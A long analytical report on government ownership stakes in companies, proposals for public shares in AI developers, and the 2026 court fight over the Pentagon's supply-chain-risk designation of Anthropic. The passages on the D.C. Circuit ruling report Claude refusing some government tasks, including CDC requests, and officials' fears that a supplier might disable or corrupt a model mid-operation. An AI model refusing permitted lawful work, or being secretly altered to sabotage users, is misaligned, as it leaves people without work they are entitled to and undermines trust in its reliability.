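Before the First World War the Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil, which made its ships faster but dependent on a fuel that Britain hardly produced. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company had found a large oilfield in Persia, now Iran, in 1908, but it was short of money, and its directors warned that Royal Dutch Shell might take it over. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, persuaded the cabinet to invest £2.2 million in the company, nearly all in new ordinary shares. The Commons approved the purchase in June 1914 by 254 votes to 18. The navy also signed a long-term contract for fuel oil and kept the price secret.

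The government could appoint two directors to Anglo-Persian's board, with a veto over any board decision. The Treasury promised in a letter that they would use the veto only on general policy, such as foreign and military affairs or a sale of the business, and would leave commercial decisions alone. The company needed that promise because it still had private shareholders, who had not invested to supply the navy cheaply. The two directors appear never to have formally used the veto.

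An unused veto can still make a board cautious, but the British government's stake in BP, about half the company, gave it little control in the 1973 oil emergency. After Arab producers cut supplies, the prime minister, Edward Heath, asked BP to favour Britain over its other customers. BP's chairman, Eric Drake, replied that he had contracts with other countries and would need a written order naming those he should let down, but Heath did not give him one.

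Foreign governments took Britain's stake in BP more seriously than the company's managers did. Many Iranians saw BP as an arm of the British government, and Iran nationalized the company's operations there in 1951. Britain sold most of its shares between 1977 and 1987. Ministers wanted the money, and those in Margaret Thatcher's government also thought the state should not own companies.

### AIG and General Motors, 2008–2013

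The US government owned parts of companies much earlier than this. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* begins its history with the government's minority stakes in the country's first two national banks. But until recently, government ownership was largely "an emergency, temporary measure", according to The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026).

The insurer AIG had guaranteed vast amounts of mortgage-linked debt and by September 2008 could not meet its obligations. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion at a high interest rate and demanded 79.9 per cent of the company in return. Officials replaced the chief executive at once. The government later raised its total commitment to $182 billion. It sold its last shares in December 2012 and reported an overall gain of $22.7 billion.

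President George W. Bush gave General Motors its first emergency loans in December 2008. The following spring Barack Obama's officials rejected the company's recovery plan and made its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign. They then took GM through bankruptcy, where a new company bought the good assets and left many of the debts behind. The government put in about $50 billion and received 61 per cent of the new company. Obama promised to stay out of daily management and to sell as soon as he sensibly could. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion.

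AIG's former chief executive, Hank Greenberg, sued over the rescue through his investment company, Starr International. In 2015 a trial judge agreed with him that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand AIG shares in return for its loan, but awarded him nothing because without the loan shareholders would have been left with a bankrupt company. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017, holding that any such claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. In GM's case, an appeals court held in 2016 that the bankruptcy sale did not protect the new company from some claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known of the defect and had not warned drivers.

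Congress closely monitored the $700 billion fund that paid for GM's rescue and part of AIG's. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) lists among the safeguards a special inspector general who reported every quarter, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers could not find out what the companies were doing with the money.

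Both companies needed cash within days or weeks, so the government could dictate terms that a healthy company would have refused. It used its power mostly to get the companies ready for sale.

### Intel's promised grants

Intel was struggling in the summer of 2025 but was not about to go bankrupt. The government had promised it about $7.8 billion under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, and had paid $2.2 billion of that. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department shares in exchange for the rest.

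Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, sets out the terms. The government would release $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and pay $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. In return it would get 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at an average of $20.47 each, less than the market price. Intel put more than a third of the shares in escrow, to be handed over as the Secure Enclave money arrived. The deal also freed Intel from most of the obligations attached to its grants, and Roytburg notes that the government gave up its right to claw back the $2.2 billion already paid or share in the profits from it.

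The government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information. It can vote its shares only as the board recommends, unless a proposal would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. Its votes therefore give it little power to supervise Intel's managers.

The part of the agreement that most influences Intel's strategy is a warrant, an option to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. The government can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent before late August 2030. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen to about $97, making the government's holding worth $42 billion. At that price the warrant would be worth more than $18 billion to the government, nearly all of it at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's board may legally sell control of the foundry, but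 it would have to explain that loss to its investors.

LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* criticises the deal from the left for giving the public no control. It warns that other companies could ask for "public capital without accountability" too. Intel warned investors that a future court or Congress might find the deal unlawful, and that foreign governments might place new restrictions on a company whose largest shareholder is the US government. Customers outside the United States provided 76 per cent of Intel's revenue in 2024. BP's history in Iran suggests that the risk of foreign restrictions is real, and AI developers with many foreign customers would face it too.

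### The golden share in US Steel

The government put no money into US Steel and gets no dividends from it, yet it can decide much more there than at Intel. Japan's Nippon Steel needed federal approval to buy the company for $14.1 billion, and the price of approval in June 2025 was a golden share. Trump or an official he chooses must consent before the company takes certain decisions. Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) sets out the main ones:

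- closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant before June 2027, or any other US Steel plant before June 2035, apart from temporary stoppages;
- cutting or delaying $10.8 billion of planned investment;
- making major changes in where it buys raw materials and steel;
- changing its name or moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

The agreement even limits how far the company can cut its prices. A majority owner would normally make these decisions, and the government's power over them doesn't depend on how many shares it holds.

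The government may not transfer the golden share, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Its consent powers belong to Trump by name while he is president; under other presidents, S&P Global reports, they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The companies had announced that the government would choose one "independent director". Trump appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, in a November 2025 letter, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, but he is hardly independent of the president, since he keeps the seat only while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

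### Forty companies and no exit plan

By July 2026 the administration had made about thirty such deals, worth $26.7 billion, in rare-earth mining, quantum computing and other industries. Roytburg points out that the government keeps no single ledger of its holdings. The most complete public list comes from a think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations. Four agencies hold the stakes, but only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to invest in poorer countries, has clear legal authority to own shares. The Pentagon has never given a legal basis for its stakes, and *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) finds that the likely justifications do not hold up.

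The count had reached forty by November, when Klaassen (2026) argued in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that these holdings are "bids for control, without an exit strategy". She contrasts them with past bailouts, which were rescues. Her claim about control fits US Steel well, because the government has consent rights that last for years and a share it cannot sell. It fits Intel less well, because the government gave away its votes there. She is right that neither holding has an exit strategy. The Intel agreement has let the government sell through large public offerings since August 2026, but never requires it to.

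The government may also find it hard to sell its Intel shares. Mark Malek, whose firm owns Intel shares, told Fortune (2026) that the government's investment had turned the stock around, and that he had not bought more because nobody knew what would happen if the government withdrew. If other investors hold Intel because they expect the government to support the company, a sale would lower the share price and erase part of the government's gain.

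The administration presents the purchases as good business. When it decided to turn Intel's grants into shares, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "America should get the benefit of the bargain", as quoted in Value the Markets' *Trump turns $11.1B in US government funds into a 10% stake*. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called the Intel shares a "down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", a state-owned investment fund. The Intel holding grew from $8.9 billion to $42 billion in eleven months, which is a strong argument for asking for shares when the government subsidises a company. That gain is not evidence about whether the government should decide where US Steel buys its ore, but the administration has defended taking shares and directing companies as though they were one policy.

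A company's agreement to a deal with its regulator is weak evidence that the deal suits it. *Equity as Tribute*, an economics paper, models companies that grant passive shares to the government that regulates them. In the model, owners accept a low price for the shares if they expect kinder treatment in return. A government that can first make its threats worse can push the price down as far as the law allows, and the owners still consent because refusing would leave them worse off. The paper is theoretical, and the Intel deal also brought the company money it badly wanted. But the model explains why a voluntary sale to a regulator needs more scrutiny than a sale to an ordinary investor.

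Some companies refuse government demands for control. DeHaven (2026), in *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*, describes how Pure Lithium walked away from one. DeHaven thinks refusing is much harder for a company waiting for a federal permit or for money it has been promised. US Steel was waiting for a permit, and Intel was waiting for promised money.

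The holdings may well outlast Trump's presidency. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how to use them for their own goals after the 2028 election. Some congressional Republicans want to write the practice into law, according to the Cato Institute (2026). A later president who wants steel plants to pollute less could use a consent right that was obtained to keep them open.

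### Shares in AI developers

Trump's own idea for AI developers was vague. In June 2026 he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner in the industry, and that he would soon meet the companies to discuss it. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for doing this.

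OpenAI had already suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake and had proposed that its competitors do the same. Reuters could not confirm the report (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt. The talks came to light a week after the administration got OpenAI to delay a model, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. This resembles the situation described in *Equity as Tribute*. OpenAI may sincerely want to share its wealth, but it also had an obvious reason to please its regulator.

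Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the shares of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, through a one-time tax. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and vote them. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders wants the public to be able to block developments that would, for example, destroy large numbers of jobs. OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed the plan with Sanders, who told NPR that Altman was "not enthusiastic" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*).

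The bill is stronger on control than on money. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 per cent annual payout, or $350 billion, could give every American more than $1,000 a year. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because private shareholders would own the other half of the companies, total dividends would have to be about $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledges that many of the companies do not make a profit. The Nation (2026), which sympathises with public stakes, warns that the shares could become nearly worthless if AI turns out to be a bubble, and considers money a fairly small part of the case for owning them.

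In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders consider the possibility of such a crash. They argue that the two companies may never earn a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and compete with free ones that are nearly as good. They propose that the government turn both companies into public agencies if investors give up on them. Their research would continue in something like a national laboratory, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

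Schneier and Sanders would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let those who objected leave. This is the weakest part of their plan, because if competitors at home or abroad were still hiring, the new agency might lose its researchers and be left with ageing models.

| Proposal | Government's share | Government's say | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's June idea | Not specified | Not specified | No deal announced |
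| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | Not reported | No transfer announced |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% | A commission votes the shares | Not passed; lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 |
| Schneier and Sanders | 100% | Full control | Depends on a market collapse that has not happened |

Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of state ownership would share AI's gains and which would improve public oversight. This is more useful than treating them as stronger and weaker versions of the same policy, as much of the public argument does. A 5 per cent holding on Intel's terms would share a little of the gains but would not improve oversight. A golden share like the one in US Steel would let officials veto decisions such as the release of a model, but would bring the public no money.

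### Thierer's objections

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects all of these plans. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and share stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization, and thinks both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, and that competition among many companies reveals it. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies to support and which designs to pursue. He also fears for free speech, since AI systems now supply much of what people read.

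The armed forces' failure to pick the integrated circuit in the 1950s is good evidence for Thierer's point about technical choices. It counts against Senator Sanders's commission more than against a non-voting stake, which would leave those choices to the managers. A non-voting stake would still give the government a financial reason to favour the companies it partly owned over new competitors when it awarded contracts or wrote safety rules.

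Thierer would use broad taxes and general regulation instead. Taxes are hard to fault as a way to raise money, since the federal government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits without having to own shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes on AI companies, or on capital gains, could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. For people who worry mainly about who decides what gets built, the alternative to ownership is regulation, because taxes don't address that concern.

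### What Anthropic would cost

The cost of buying an AI developer outright became easier to estimate in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, an Associated Press report, valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day, when the shares closed 17 per cent above their offer price. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune. Scaling the first-day valuation to that share price gives about $2.2 trillion.

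Annual federal spending is about $7 trillion, according to The Nation, so buying Anthropic would cost a little under a third of a year's spending. The $26.7 billion that the administration had invested in all its companies by July would buy about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic. The government could borrow the money and would own something valuable in return. But federal budget rules, as Roytburg explains, count a purchase of shares as money spent and have almost no way to record what the shares are worth afterwards.

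If the government took Anthropic, it would still have to pay for it. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation", which courts generally define as the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. Courts measure what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained, so shareholders would not receive more just because the president thought Anthropic vital to national security. Courts also disregard changes in value caused by the taking itself. If the shares fell because investors expected a seizure, the government would still owe the price before the fall. It is much less certain whether that protection would cover a fall caused by an earlier penalty, such as a supply-chain-risk designation.

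A temporary takeover requires compensation too. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners for lost customers as well as for the use of the building. For an AI developer, the equivalent loss could be very large, because its customers could switch to a competitor within hours and might not come back.

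Senator Sanders's plan is meant to avoid compensating shareholders by calling the transfer of their shares a tax, which normally requires no compensation. Shareholders would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them set aside part of their crop for it. A demand for half of a company's shares looks more like that than like an ordinary tax bill, though no court has ruled on anything similar.

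Companies that hand over shares by agreement give up most of these protections, which is one reason the administration prefers to bargain. The government could also pay less by waiting until investors have abandoned a company, when just compensation might be very little, as Greenberg's lawsuit over AIG showed. Schneier and Sanders's plan would then be cheap to start but more expensive to continue, because the government would have to cover the losses that had driven the investors away.

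## Who controls the use and release of AI models, 2023–2026

In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to decide how it could use Claude, but it did not try to buy the company or take shares in it. Anthropic insisted on ruling out two uses. When they could not agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A judge in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Meanwhile, officials were gaining a say in when AI developers release their models, although no law required developers to get permission first.

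### The contract and the two refused uses

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Officials also gave the company a top secret clearance after vetting it for eighteen months.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave ordinary customers, letting it use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the government version of Claude and had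 no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new use of Claude, on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the armed forces and their contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

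Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with him. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible new kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better models might resolve his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen his objection to surveillance. A promise to obey the law would not resolve the surveillance objection either, because he thought the law had gaps. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

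### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would not get a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it work without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

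At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing six months for those that relied on them. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that covered Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing and also sell to the Pentagon.

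The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day, and Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. In the memo, Michael described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party", warned that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation, and complained about what the company had told the press. Yet on the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

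Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of Trump's order. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. The government could therefore threaten far more of Anthropic's income than it provided.

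### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, protects the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under it.

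| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the law guards against | Sabotaging or "otherwise subvert[ing]" a system | Sabotaging or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | The law requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
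| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. In August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 definition, because Congress had aimed the law at hidden sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He never explained to Congress why milder measures would not work. The Pentagon's intelligence under secretary should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract.

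The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

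She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied heavily on Michael's memo, which gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk rating. She also found that the government had denied the company the hearing it was entitled to before such a penalty.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court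 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that too (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026). After Lin's ruling, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

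Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Rao. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the majority's reading of the law in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Under that reading, to "manipulate" a product meant only to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" its use meant only to decline to allow it, so a company could do both with good intentions. Katsas wrote that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those refusals had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for.

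The wording of the two laws explains only part of the disagreement, because both courts also ruled on the First Amendment. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, but Lin found that officials would not have gone so far if the company had refused quietly. They also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. While talking to a software supplier, an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, which satisfied Lin, but Katsas thought the episode left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

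The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic. Both looked much more like punishment than the exclusion from Pentagon supply chains that the D.C. Circuit reviewed. This difference makes the two outcomes easier to reconcile, although the courts' findings about the government's motive still conflict.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

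Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson of the D.C. Circuit dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that Anthropic was not one. In a passage that CCIA quotes, she warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" its product. Software companies routinely sell licences with limits on use, so many could fit that description.

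The majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one of the acts on its list. Henderson's reading makes better sense of the whole list, which begins with sabotage. Readers would not normally expect a law about sabotage to cover a company that openly refuses a contract term. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes a related argument from the law's history, criticising the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

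On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

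Contractors had to respond to the designation before the courts finished. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation does not require contractors to stop using the products for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but a cautious company may find that simpler than keeping two sets of software.

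### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their equipment will do any lawful task they give it. Nobody can fully predict how a large AI model will behave, and a supplier that trains its own values into the model adds to that uncertainty. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier taking on essential military work while keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

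Ending Anthropic's contract might not have solved the Pentagon's problem, because other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the armed forces. The 2018 law let the Pentagon exclude Claude from those products too. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules also cover subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had never mentioned the use of Claude in other contractors' products.

Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers. The company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) opens by stating that the case is not about forcing the Pentagon to do business with Anthropic. Anthropic objects to the use of an anti-sabotage law against an American company that had stated its conditions in advance and offered to help its customer leave. Amodei had also said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

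The government's conduct strengthens Anthropic's case. If officials had feared sabotage, they would hardly have threatened, in the same meeting, to compel the company to supply Claude, because a company working under compulsion has more reason to sabotage its product. Michael also would not have been close to signing a contract two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat. The Pentagon could explain both the threat and the negotiations by saying that it valued Claude and distrusted only Anthropic's terms, but it would then be conceding that the dispute was about the terms. On the evidence in Lin's order, the claim that Anthropic might corrupt its own models is very weak. The concern that Claude might refuse a lawful task is much stronger, and it would justify buying a different model.

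### Buying elsewhere and punishing a supplier

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), steel companies challenged the minimum wages that the labour secretary had set for government suppliers. The Supreme Court held that the government, like a private buyer, could choose whom to deal with and on what terms. Lin cited the case and wrote that the Pentagon could pick any AI supplier it liked.

A useful test is whether an ordinary customer could have done the same thing. An airline can stop buying an engine and tell its maintenance contractors not to fit that engine to its aircraft, but it cannot forbid them to work with the engine's maker when serving other customers.

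| Government action | Could an ordinary customer do it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying Claude for the Pentagon | Yes | Anthropic does not dispute the right |
| Exclude Claude from contractors' work for the Pentagon | Usually, though without an official finding of a security risk | Upheld under the 2018 law; rehearing requested |
| Order every federal agency to stop using Claude | In part, for its own branches | Lin ruled against most of the agencies that carried it out |
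| Forbid military contractors any dealings with Anthropic | No | Struck down; the government conceded that no law allowed it |
| Threaten criminal consequences | No | No charges announced |

Lin relied on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) in rejecting the government's claim that a contract dispute could not involve free speech. The NRA alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurance companies to stop dealing with it because of its views on guns. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if the allegations were true, would violate the First Amendment. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings likewise put pressure on a critic through other companies.

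The exclusion under the 2018 law is the hardest case to judge. The Pentagon can reasonably say that it is choosing what goes into its own systems, but the formal finding that Anthropic endangers national security also damages its reputation with customers who have nothing to do with the military. If the ruling survives, an AI developer negotiating with the Pentagon will have to consider that it could lose more than the contract by refusing a term. The government also had another supplier ready, since OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

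Anthropic's continued growth does not prove that the punishment was harmless. Lin's March order blocked most of the punishment within a month, so the company never felt its full effect. Lin gave the same reason for rejecting government lawyers' argument that Anthropic's rising value showed the punishment had done no harm.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

If Hegseth had carried out his threat to compel Anthropic, he would have raised a question that the courts nearly answered ten years earlier. In December 2015 a married couple killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone but could not read its contents, because the phone imposed growing delays between passcode guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones.

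On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off these protections, so that the FBI could try every possible passcode by computer. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. It also relied on a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court let a judge make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court had considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on it was and whether investigators needed its help.

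The government argued that the phone would accept only software signed by Apple, that the order concerned one phone, and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. Apple answered that the telephone company had provided equipment and services it already used, whereas the FBI wanted Apple to create something new that would weaken its own product. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that Congress had chosen not to impose such a duty, and that forcing engineers to write code was forcing them to speak. It feared that prosecutors would soon bring it many more phones.

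On 29 February, in a separate drug case, Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn accepted Apple's argument about Congress. His decision did not bind the court in California. On 21 March, the day before the hearing there, the government asked for a delay because someone outside the FBI had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and dropped its demand. In April it also gave up the Brooklyn case, after someone supplied the passcode.

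The courts therefore never settled whether the government can force a company to write software, or whether the First Amendment protects a company that refuses.

The Apple case is a closer precedent for an order to retrain Claude than for what Hegseth demanded in February 2026. Apple's engineers would have had to build a new tool, while Anthropic could have met his demand by signing a different contract, at least for limits that existed only in the contract. The FBI also needed Apple's help with the phone until it found another way in. The Pentagon could buy from OpenAI or Google, which makes it harder to show that it needed to compel Anthropic. In both disputes the government found another option and left unresolved whether it could compel the company.

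The government also did not penalise Apple for refusing. It criticised the company in court and in the press, but did not tell federal agencies to stop buying iPhones or forbid contractors to deal with Apple. Apple faced some legal fees and bad publicity in 2016, whereas Anthropic's refusal in 2026 put billions of dollars of its revenue at risk.

### The precedents the participants used

The people in these disputes seldom made the grand historical comparisons that commentators prefer. Anthropic's lawyers mostly cited cases about smaller companies that the government had shut out. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), a company that supplied dairy products to American bases abroad had lost contracts because officials doubted its integrity. The D.C. Circuit held that the officials should have told the company about the accusation and let it respond. In *Ralls* (2014),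 the same court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind an order to give up its American wind farms. Anthropic also cited Jenner & Block's successful challenge to an executive order that Trump issued against the law firm in 2025.

The table of authorities in Anthropic's brief lists neither the Apple dispute nor *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel seizure case. The company did use *Youngstown* in California to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to drop Claude. Lin rejected that argument because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority over what agencies buy. But she cited the same case as support for her power to stop officials from carrying out a president's unlawful order. Like the steel companies, which had sued the commerce secretary, Anthropic sued the agencies and their heads instead of Trump.

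The law professor Alan Rozenshtein filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also supported the company, as did 149 former judges and a group of former military leaders.

Sam Altman came closest to invoking the Manhattan Project when he said that a government project might have been the better way to build AGI. Such a project would have avoided a dispute over a supplier's terms, because it would have had no supplier. It would not have removed disagreement about how the technology should be used, as Szilard's conflicts with the Army showed.

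### Who decides when a model is released

Governments began asking to test AI models before release in 2023. That July, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before releasing them, partly with independent experts. In November, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one of its own. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

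Under these agreements, officials could test a model and tell the company what they found, but could not stop its release. In April 2026, Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos from the public and share it only with selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

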